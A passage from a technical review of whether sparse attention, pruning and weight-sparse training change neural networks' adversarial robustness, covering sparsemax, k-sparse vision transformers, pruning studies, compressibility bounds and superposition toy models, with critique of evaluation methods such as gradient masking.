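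Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative. Sparsemax picks the weights closest to the scores in Euclidean distance, among all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The solution is

p_i = max(0, z_i − τ),

where z_i is the score of token i and the threshold τ makes the weights add up to one. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. If all three kept a weight, τ would be (0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.17, and the third weight would be negative, so that token drops out. With the other two, τ is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

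*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) introduced a family of functions called entmax to attention. A parameter α controls the sparsity, from softmax at α = 1 to sparsemax at α = 2. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) let each attention head in a translation model learn its own α. Some heads became very sparse while others stayed dense, and translations were slightly better than with softmax on all four language pairs.

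Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores and applies softmax only to those. The language model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a version of it to save computation, in which a small separate module picks the tokens.

| Method | Score 1.0 | Score 0.5 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

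With sparsemax and entmax, a token that crosses the threshold starts from a weight of zero, so the output changes gradually. With top-k attention, the output can jump. If the third token's score rises past 0.5, its weight goes from 0 to 0.38 and the second token's weight drops from 0.38 to 0. Jumps like this kept PGD from finding adversarial examples for k-WTA networks.

### What a zero weight does to an attack

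Suppose an attacker can change only the third token. With sparsemax, the change has no effect on this head's output for this query unless it raises the token's score by more than 1.25, to above 0.25. Beyond that point, the token's weight grows quickly. At a score of 0.5 its weight is 0.17, and at a score of 1.0 its weight is 0.5 and the second token's weight is zero.

When the token's score is below 0.25, the gradient is also exactly zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to move the token, even if a permitted change could raise the score past the threshold. With softmax, raising the token's score by a small amount t raises its weight by about 0.07t, and PGD can follow this small gradient because it uses only the sign.

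A whole transformer is easier to attack with PGD than a single head, because a token can also affect the answer through other heads and layers. PGD would have no gradient to follow only for tokens that don't affect the answer through any path. Losing the gradient along some paths could still raise the measured robust accuracy, which would be gradient masking.

Sparsemax makes the head more sensitive to the tokens that keep nonzero weight. If the first token's score rises by a small amount t, its weight rises by 0.5t with sparsemax and about 0.24t with softmax.

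Sparse attention also lacks the advantage that sparse weights give a linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attacker. That advantage came from a smaller ℓ1 norm, but attention weights always sum to one, so sparsity doesn't change their ℓ1 norm. If the weights stay fixed and an attacker can move every value vector by ε, the output can move by ε with either softmax or sparsemax. If the attacker's combined change to all the value vectors is instead limited to an ℓ2 norm of ε, the output can move by 0.68ε with softmax and 0.79ε with sparsemax in the example above. The gap can be much wider. For example, the output can move by only 0.07ε for a head that averages 196 image patches equally, but by ε for a head that attends to a single patch.

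### K-sparse attention in vision transformers

The most direct test of sparse attention as a defence comes from Amini and Ghaemmaghami (2022), in *Towards Robust Visual Transformer Networks via K-Sparse Attention*. They used a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, with six attention layers. Their training method pushes each patch to attend to at most K others:

1. Copy each list of attention weights, and set all but the K largest values in the copy to zero.
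2. Adjust the network to classify images well while keeping its actual attention weights close to the copy.
3. Repeat, with a heavier and heavier penalty for the difference.

The cut-off seems to exist only in this penalty, since the algorithm returns ordinary network parameters. If so, the unwanted attention weights would be tiny but not zero, and weak gradients would still flow through them.

Amini and Ghaemmaghami tested the networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They plotted accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks and concluded that sparse attention improved robustness. However, the CIFAR-10 plots cover perturbation limits of around 0.005, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

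They also ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

| Sparse layers | Success, ℓ2 version | ℓ2 size of change | Success, ℓ∞ version | ℓ∞ size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.74 | 81% | 0.033 |
| Third only | 61% | 0.83 | 76% | 0.036 |
| Fifth only | 56% | 0.90 | 77% | 0.036 |
| All six | 56% | 0.93 | 75% | 0.036 |

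Sparse attention lowered the success rate of both versions of the attack by six percentage points, and the attack needed somewhat larger changes. The effect is consistent but small, and it doesn't grow steadily with sparsity, since making only the fifth layer sparse did as much against the ℓ2 version as making all six sparse. The success rate against the standard network was also suspiciously low, at 62%. This attack normally has no limit on the size of its changes, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time. It was probably searching poorly, and the six-point difference may only mean that one network was harder to search than the other.

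Amini and Ghaemmaghami's explanation adds to this doubt. They credit the robustness to "blocking back-propagation through irrelevant paths". Attackers use back-propagation to compute gradients, so blocking it may only mask the gradients. The robustness is real only if those paths stay blocked under every allowed change to the input.

An adaptive attack could check this, but the reported tests don't include one. FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner all follow the network's gradients. An attacker could instead flatten the attention weights on the backward pass only (a form of BPDA), or reward changes that raise the scores of ignored patches. Even a standard gradient-free attack would have helped. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a different redesign of attention, reports results under AutoAttack and SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from random nearby points. Without such a check, the k-sparse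 results are compatible with a small real gain or with none.

### Drawing attention to one patch

An attacker can also try to make a network attend to the wrong place. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this to DeiT models, a family of vision transformers, by changing a single patch that covers 1/196 of the image. The attack picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels over 250 steps to raise both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives in every layer.

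They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows robust accuracy with one patch changed.

| Limit on each pixel in the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| None | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer was more robust to faint changes and much less robust to strong ones. The parts of the attack that target attention contributed only a little to its weakness against strong changes. With no limit on the strength of the changes, attacking a random patch left DeiT-S with 7.41% accuracy. For the larger DeiT-B, adding the attention term lowered accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%.

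These models all have dense attention, so Patch-Fool doesn't show what sparsity would change. The formulas suggest that sparsemax could make it easier for one patch to capture the attention. Under sparsemax, a patch gets all the attention if its score exceeds every other by at least 1. Under softmax, with 195 other patches at equal scores, a lead of 1 would give it 1.4% of the attention, and it would need a lead of about 5.3 to get half. The difference may be smaller in trained networks, because they can learn larger or smaller scores to compensate.

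However, Patch-Fool as published might fail against sparsemax even if the model isn't robust, because the attention term in its loss has no gradient when a patch's weight is zero. The attacker would do better to target the attention scores, as *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) does with a loss term based on the dot products of keys and queries.

Sparsity can also give attackers a new target. Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *DeSparsify* by altering images so that a transformer kept more of the uninformative patches it normally discards. This raised its number of operations by up to 74%.

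### Is spread-out attention more robust?

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue in *PatchGuard* that overly sparse attention makes a network easier to attack. They studied vision transformers that locate abnormal regions in brain scans. They sorted the scans into five groups by how many patches each patch attended to in the last layer, then measured how much PGD reduced localisation accuracy. Accuracy fell less on scans with more widely spread attention. This held with and without adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network had wider attention overall.

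This is only a correlation, since scans with wide attention may be easier for other reasons. Nafez and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it gives only an upper bound on the input change an attacker needs. The bound is larger when attention is spread out, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the attacker needs a larger change. Fu and colleagues report a similar pattern in ordinary image classification. Under standard attacks, transformers that restrict attention to nearby patches were less robust than those with global attention, although their architectures also differed in other ways.

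Sharper attention can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks even when none of its weights are exactly zero. Differential attention computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first, which suppresses whatever they have in common. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) points out that the two maps can respond to a perturbation in opposite directions. If they respond equally strongly and the multiple is 0.8, its usual starting value, the combined map then changes 1.8 times as much as one map alone, compared with 0.2 times if they respond in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, attacks on differential attention generally succeeded at least as often as attacks on standard attention. Stacking many layers gave some protection, but only against small perturbations.

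*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) suggests the opposite for vision-language models. It examined adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP and estimated how much each first-layer attention head contributed to robustness. The heads that helped most concentrated on blank white regions of the image, while heads that slightly reduced robustness had more diffuse attention that followed the image's content. Concentrated attention can therefore be robust if it hardly depends on the input, but researchers can learn little from a map of such attention about what the network detects in the image.

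### Whether sparse attention identifies the important words

Correia and colleagues found that sparse heads in their translation models specialised more clearly than dense ones. This doesn't show that the non-zero weights identify the words that determined an answer. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested whether they do in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), using classifiers for film reviews and newsgroup posts. Each classifier applied attention to the outputs of an encoder, which was either a recurrent network or a small transformer.

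They used gradients to rank the words and encoder outputs by estimated importance, then compared these rankings with the attention weights. The table gives the rank correlations for IMDb film reviews, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Encoder and attention | Correlation with important words | Correlation with important encoder outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 |
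| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Sparse attention identified the important encoder outputs almost perfectly, but it identified the important words less accurately. Each encoder output shares a position with one word but also carries information from many others. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where one word determines an output, to 1, where all words matter equally. The sparsemax classifiers scored between 0.46 and 0.91.

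With the recurrent encoder, however, the correlation with important words rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on another set of film reviews. Meister and colleagues also cite an experiment by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention helped explain a model's decisions. They call their analysis preliminary and conclude that nobody should assume, without specific evidence, that sparse attention aids interpretation.

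### Smaller circuits after sparse post-training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) further trained two pretrained language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo (7 billion), to use as few attention connections as possible. The method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training reduces the expected number of open gates, but the pressure to close them weakens whenever the model's prediction loss rises above a set target.

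GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. Their losses rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, this took 9 heads in the sparse version and 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

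Some of the reduction in connections is automatic, because the sparse models have more than 200 times fewer of them to begin with. The reduction in heads is more informative, because training didn't directly limit the number of heads.

These findings are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues, who applied sparsemax to the attention over the encoder's outputs, after the encoder had already mixed the words. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in every layer, which leaves far fewer routes for mixing. Unlike Meister and colleagues, they asked which heads and connections produce an answer. A small circuit can show this, but the vectors that pass through it can still combine information from several words. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

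They tested the sparse models on standard benchmarks and on finding information in long texts, but not under adversarial attack. No follow-up from 2026 appears to have measured adversarial robustness either. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list only one limitation of attention-sparse training, that it requires fine-tuning a trained model.

A robustness test of these models would need an adaptive attack, because the gates switch abruptly and, during training, at random. Training avoids this problem with a smooth substitute for the gates on the backward pass, which an attacker could reuse for BPDA. Transferring attacks from the original model would be a weaker test, since on two GPT-2 tasks only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after sparsification.

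## Comparisons of dense networks with pruned and weight-sparse ones

To prune a network, engineers train a dense one, set its least important weights to zero and retrain the rest. They do this mainly to save memory and computation, so most of the evidence on sparse weights and robustness comes from research on compression. Interpretability researchers began using weight sparsity later, and train language models to be far sparser than most pruned networks.

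### Three early studies

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned image classifiers in rounds, each time zeroing the smallest third of the remaining weights and then retraining. They tested the resulting networks against FGSM (a single gradient step), a randomised version of FGSM, and two attacks that search for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), but not against PGD.

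For linear classifiers, pruning improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks, as the dual-norm argument predicts. For deep networks, it improved robustness to both, until the networks became too sparse. Guo and colleagues found that robustness also rose and then fell when they made activations sparse instead, by penalising the activations' size during training on MNIST.

| Network | Inactive units before the last layer | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, FGSM at 0.1 | Average change DeepFool needed (ℓ2) |
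|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 98% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so someone who checked only that would not notice the loss of robustness in the sparsest networks.

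Guo and colleagues noted that two workshop papers from the same year had reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, Luyu Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) found that pruning made networks easier to attack. They removed weights in one go, retrained once, and kept the smallest network that was still as accurate as the original. The other paper shares its title and four of its authors with a conference paper, *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*, in which Siyue Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues present pruning as a defence. They pruned over 20 rounds and stopped when the network was a seventh of its original size.

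The table shows the share of MNIST images that withstood each attack. The two LeNets are heavily compressed networks that Guo and colleagues downloaded, the four-layer network is Luyu Wang's, and the seven-layer network is Siyue Wang's.

| Network | Weights at zero | Attack | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | FGSM, 0.1 | 26.6% | 38.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | FGSM, 0.1 | 78.9% | 67.9% |
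| Four-layer | 98% | FGSM, 0.1 | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Four-layer | 98% | PGD, 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Seven-layer | about 86% | FGSM, 0.1 | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Seven-layer | about 86% | FGSM, 0.25 | 54.4% | 79.8% |
| Seven-layer | about 86% | Carlini–Wagner, no limit | 0.4% | 3.0% |

### Why they disagreed

A reviewer of Guo and colleagues' NeurIPS paper complained that it didn't address the conflict with the workshop papers. Much of the conflict probably comes from how far each group pruned. Luyu Wang and colleagues chose the sparsest network that kept its accuracy, and Guo and colleagues also found harm at that level of sparsity. Siyue Wang and colleagues stopped pruning much earlier. This doesn't explain everything, since the pruned LeNet-300-100 did better than the dense one under FGSM, even with 98.2% of its weights at zero. It did worse under DeepFool, where the average change needed to fool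 it fell from 1.39 to 1.11.

The choice of attack matters too. None of the undefended networks withstood a strong attack at a normal limit, so the studies mostly compared how quickly fragile networks fail. FGSM can also make a network look more robust than it is. Siyue Wang and colleagues combined pruning with a second defence that multiplies the final layer's weights by a constant. This leaves the ranking of the classes essentially unchanged, so an image that fooled the network before should still fool it. Yet it cut FGSM's success rate at a limit of 0.25 from 20.2% to 1.1%, presumably because larger outputs make the network more confident and shrink the gradient of the loss. If pruning and retraining also make a network more confident, they could make it look more robust to FGSM in the same way.

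Their CIFAR-10 results also call for caution because one attack succeeded less often when it was allowed larger changes. Against the pruned network, this multi-step gradient attack succeeded 25.3% of the time at a limit of 0.1 and 19.3% of the time at 0.25. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so an attack that searched well would have succeeded at least as often.

The Carlini–Wagner results are better evidence for a real gain, because that attack works on the outputs before softmax, so confidence alone is less likely to make it fail. On CIFAR-10, the average change to an image that the attack needed rose from 2.06 to 3.55 after pruning. But it failed on 15% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, so its search was incomplete. The gradually pruned networks also had many rounds of retraining that the dense ones lacked, which could also have affected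 their robustness.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the benefit. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. They prove that if weights drop out at random, an upper bound on the expected constant falls as more of them drop out. But in their proof sketch, the bound falls because every unit in the last hidden layer becomes more likely to switch off, in which case the network's input no longer affects its output. The proof therefore has little bearing on a pruned network that still classifies well.

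*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) argues that weights closer to zero give a smaller Lipschitz constant. But retraining can enlarge the remaining weights, and smaller weights can also shrink the margin an attacker has to overcome.

### Pruning together with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are robust enough to compare at the usual perturbation limits. Luyu Wang and colleagues found that removing individual weights from such networks changed their robustness very little. On CIFAR-10, removing 70% of the weights changed accuracy under PGD from 47.1% to 47.3%. On MNIST, removing 85% lowered it from 92.5% to 92.0%, and removing 94% lowered it to 90.6%. Removing whole filters (all the weights that produce one channel) did more damage on MNIST, where accuracy under PGD was 75.4% with 65% of the parameters gone.

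Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, pruned networks during adversarial training rather than after it. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. The first is trained to classify attacked images, and the second is the nearest set of weights with the required number of zeros. A penalty gradually pulls the two together.

The table shows their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on unaltered images followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The pruned networks all started at width 16 and were pruned by removing whole filters.

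| Final width | Trained at this width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| 2 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 16 | 82.71% / 49.31% | – |

A pruned network is more robust than one trained from scratch at the same size, but less robust than the large network it was pruned from. The advantage over small networks can be large. On MNIST, the smallest network trained from scratch reached only 11.35% accuracy, with or without an attack. A network pruned to the same size from one eight times as wide reached 92.16% under a PGD attack.

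This advantage comes more from training than from sparsity. Removing whole filters leaves a narrower network that is otherwise dense, so both networks in each row have the same architecture. Ye and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reaches good solutions more easily in large networks and gets stuck in small ones. When they compared pruning schemes, pruning individual weights preserved robustness best and pruning whole filters preserved it worst.

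Later work mostly agrees that pruning reduces robustness unless the pruning method takes robustness into account. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes a framework that combines pruning, lower numerical precision and adversarial training. The framework's results support a three-way trade-off between accuracy, robustness and compression. The review also covers a robustness-aware pruning method that learns an importance score for each weight. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) argues that evaluating this method at only one perturbation limit is not enough to support a general claim.

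### When a few neurons or directions dominate

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, looked at a property that networks can have before anyone prunes them. A layer is compressible if a few of its parts account for nearly all of its weight. They studied two kinds of part:

- For *neuron compressibility*, the parts are neurons. Each neuron's size is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights.
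- For *spectral compressibility*, the parts are directions. Any weight matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the stretching factors are its singular values. If only a few are large, the matrix is close to low-rank.

They argue that concentrating a layer's weight in a few parts makes those parts very sensitive. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values of 1. Its overall size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values), is 10. If only four singular values are nonzero and they are equal, each must be 5 to give the same norm, so an attacker's change to the input along one of those directions has five times the effect.

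The theorem for singular values is

largest singular value ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − b) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F,

where h is the layer's width, k is the number of dominant singular values, e is the share of the total that the others contribute, and ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The spread b measures inequality among the dominant values: the kth largest is 1 − b times the largest. The lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have two dominant entries that supply 12/14 of the total, but the spread is 0.8 in the first and zero in the second. A smaller k or a larger spread raises the bound. It can be loose, however. In the example with four singular values it gives 25, when the true value is 5.

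Barsbey and colleagues multiply such bounds across layers, with a correction for alignment between layers, to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The correction accounts for cases where one layer amplifies a direction but the next layer does not respond to it, so the amplification does no harm. For a two-class problem, the average loss under attack is then at most the ordinary loss plus the product of the attack limit, this bound and the norm of the final layer's weights.

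An attack may do less damage than the upper bound allows. In tests on MNIST, the bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss, but the two rose and fell together.

### Measuring the loss of robustness

Barsbey and colleagues made networks compressible and then attacked them with an improved version of PGD. To make networks compressible by neuron, they used group lasso, a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights toward zero together. To make them compressible by singular value, they penalised the sum of the singular values or built each layer as a product of two narrow matrices. These penalties can also shrink all the weights, which alone would make a network less sensitive. To rule out this effect, they held the overall size of each layer's weights fixed or used a version of the penalty that ignores scale.

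On MNIST, robust accuracy fell sharply as the penalty on singular values increased. As the theory predicts, adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant directions and changed the network's internal representation more. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of compressibility reduced robustness in a fully connected network and in a ResNet-18. The ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy also fell, so worse classification does not fully explain the loss. Two other architectures gave the same result on CIFAR-100 and on images of house numbers.

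These networks had no adversarial training, and Barsbey and colleagues attacked them with perturbations limited to a quarter of the usual size (about 2/255 under ℓ∞). When they repeated the experiment with adversarial training from the start and the full limits, all the networks became more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others. Ten passes of adversarial fine-tuning didn't close the gap with any mix of attacked and ordinary images they tried. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the compressible networks' lower scores.

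The weakness also carried over to other tasks. A network trained on CIFAR-100 with a neuron penalty remained less robust when it got a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Neuron compressibility also made universal perturbations (single changes that fool a network on many images) more effective. Scaling up the weights reduced robustness without making universal perturbations more effective, which supports the idea that compressibility creates a few directions in which every image is vulnerable.

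With ordinary group lasso, which also shrinks the weights, a very light penalty raised robustness slightly, but heavier ones lowered it. This may help explain the early studies. Guo and colleagues also saw robustness rise and then fall, although they pruned individual weights rather than whole neurons.

The ordinary network was more robust than the compressible networks before pruning, but its accuracy and robustness fell faster as filters were removed, so the compressible networks had an advantage after heavy pruning. Barsbey and colleagues improved the results by choosing how many filters to remove from each layer based on that layer's compressibility, and by training the largest filters to be more equal in size.

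### Scattered zeros

A network can have many zero weights without being compressible in either of these senses. The table compares three layers, each with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and a Frobenius norm of 10. In each case, an attacker can change every input by up to 0.01.

| Layer | Non-zero weights | Largest possible change in a neuron's input |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight is 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
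| Four neurons have 100 weights of 0.5, the rest have none | 400 | 0.50 |
| Every neuron has four weights of 0.5 | 400 | 0.02 |

The last two layers are equally sparse. Compared with the dense layer, the worst change is five times larger when the weights are concentrated in four neurons and five times smaller when they are scattered. The bound for neurons reflects this difference because it falls when each neuron has only a few large weights, but the bound for singular values has no term with this effect.

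Barsbey and colleagues tested this difference on MNIST with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes individual weights toward zero wherever they are. The penalty could offset the harm from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm from spectral compressibility under ℓ2 attacks. Their main finding therefore gives little reason to expect that scattered zeros make a network more vulnerable to attack, unless the zeros leave a few neurons or directions dominant.

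### Transformers trained with sparse weights

The networks with the strongest claim to interpretability have zero weights scattered throughout their matrices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where they measured a circuit.

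To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models. The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another encodes its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

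Removing these few components badly damaged performance on the task, so the models depend on them. Sparser weights also led to sparser activity in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues associate this with better features, though some components still represented several concepts.

Making a model of a given size sparser raised its pretraining loss. Using a larger model could offset this increase, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect this method to produce interpretable frontier models.

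They did fool one of the models, using what they had learned from its circuit for closing lists. To decide between one closing bracket and two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested two attacks:

- Unmatched open brackets in a code comment raise the average, so the model closes a simple list with two brackets.
- A very long nested list dilutes the average, so the model closes it with only one.

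The second attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so that weakness was not unique to sparse models. Both attacks show that an interpretable circuit can help someone find a model's errors. But they were built by hand for one task, and they do not measure whether sparse models are easier or harder to attack in general.

### Interpreting single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person can understand each remaining weight without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule picks out the Python keywords "import" and "from".

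They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. They counted a weight as interpretable if this recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and hold reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | Interpretable share of non-zero weights |
|---|---|
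| Sparse model trained on Python code by Gao's group | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training data. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed the test, though some of these may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby words can't express. The test also can't show what a weight computes, only when it matters.

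Neither this paper nor the main text of Gao and colleagues' paper compares the robust accuracy of sparse and dense models. The rules succeeded on new text from the same source, but that is not evidence of adversarial robustness because the text was not chosen to cause errors.

### A comparison that would settle it

Gao's tasks would suit a direct test of adversarial robustness. An attacker could add a comment of up to 20 tokens to each program. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the correct continuation would stay the same. The attacker would optimise the comment separately for each model, with and without gradients, and keep the most effective version. Robust accuracy would be the share of examples the model still got right.

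A sparse model with the same pretraining loss as a dense one is usually much wider, so a difference in robustness could come from its width. Comparing the sparse model with a dense one of the same architecture avoids this problem, but the dense model would predict text better. Experimenters would need both comparisons and would have to report how confidently each model answered before the attack.

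Researchers would also need to separate the effects of the two kinds of sparsity in Gao's models by training some models with only sparse weights and others with only sparse activations. If a hard cut-off sets activations to zero, as in k-WTA, the attack should use a smooth substitute for the cut-off on the backward pass.

A vision transformer trained in the same way on CIFAR-10 could be compared with a dense one at the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation limits, with and without adversarial training.

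Another important check is how evenly the remaining weights are spread. Gao and colleagues report that their training leaves many dead neurons. If those neurons have lost most of their weights, a few others could dominate the layer, and the vulnerability that Barsbey and colleagues found might appear even without anyone deliberately removing whole neurons. Gao and colleagues have published the weights of all their sparse models, so anyone could measure this now.

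## Experiments that set how many features share a layer

Sparse training might improve robustness by reducing the overlap between features. Studies of pruning and sparse attention can't confirm this, because they seldom measure that overlap. The experiments below control it more directly, by changing the training data, the width of a layer or the strength of a penalty on the weights. None of them makes the network itself sparse, so they test whether less overlap improves robustness but not whether sparse training reduces overlap.

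### Vulnerability in the first toy model

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are trained to compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Before the bias and ReLU are applied, each feature's reconstructed value is the dot product of x with that feature's row of WᵀW. The off-diagonal entries in that row are the feature's overlaps with the other features. More training data wouldn't remove these overlaps, because they are part of the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

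The attacker could change the input by up to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 length. Elhage and colleagues began with gradient attacks, but when features were very rare, the ReLU units were at zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient. This gradient masking could have made the models with the most superposition look more robust than they were. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly, which is to move the input along that feature's row of WᵀW. They used the most damaging of these attacks.

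Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, compared with a model that had none, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This fits the interference calculation for an ℓ2 attacker, in which the squared error grows with the sum of the squared entries in a row of WᵀW. For the pentagon, that sum is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, which equals its number of features per dimension.

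Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are compelling explanations that don't involve it.

### Varying how rare the features are

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models to store 100 equally important features in 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was absent from 0% to 90% of the time. Superposition began once features were absent about 40% of the time. The models then stored features in opposite pairs until features were absent about 75% of the time, when they began packing them more tightly.

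Vulnerability to the analytic attack of Elhage and colleagues had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. But that attack is designed to distort a single feature as much as possible, which may not be the best way to raise the total error. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis instead added a little noise to the input and took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

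The dip could be real. In an opposite pair, raising one feature pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. In a pentagon, raising one feature also raises its two neighbours, which can create false activations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers some support, since adversarial training of similar models dropped the features with the most interference, and those that remained had overlaps near −1, as opposite pairs do.

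The dip could also come from the attack. Units at zero have no gradient, so a single gradient step might miss changes that would switch them on. Adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because it can lead to arrangements that only hinder the attack used in training, as it did with k-WTA. The correlation of 0.99 under the analytic attack makes a large dip under that attack unlikely. Gorton and Lewis list the dip as an open question and suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others.

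Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, so the 30 models were not tested on the same inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result. When fewer features are active, fewer ReLU units are on, and an attack has fewer paths to the output. The attack limit also shrinks, because it is a fixed share of the average input's length. If feature strengths range evenly from 0 to 1, as in the original toy models, the limit falls from about 0.58 to 0.18 across the sweep. They also note that their adversarially trained models, which had less superposition on the same data, followed the same trend.

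The model without superposition also performs worse on its ordinary task. With 20 hidden units, it can represent only 20 of the 100 features. Part of its robustness comes from ignoring the other 80, which an attacker then can't use. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about real networks, arguing that if superposition causes their vulnerability, making them robust means representing fewer features and performing worse. A network could avoid this trade-off only by having more dimensions.

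### A task where the true answer is always known

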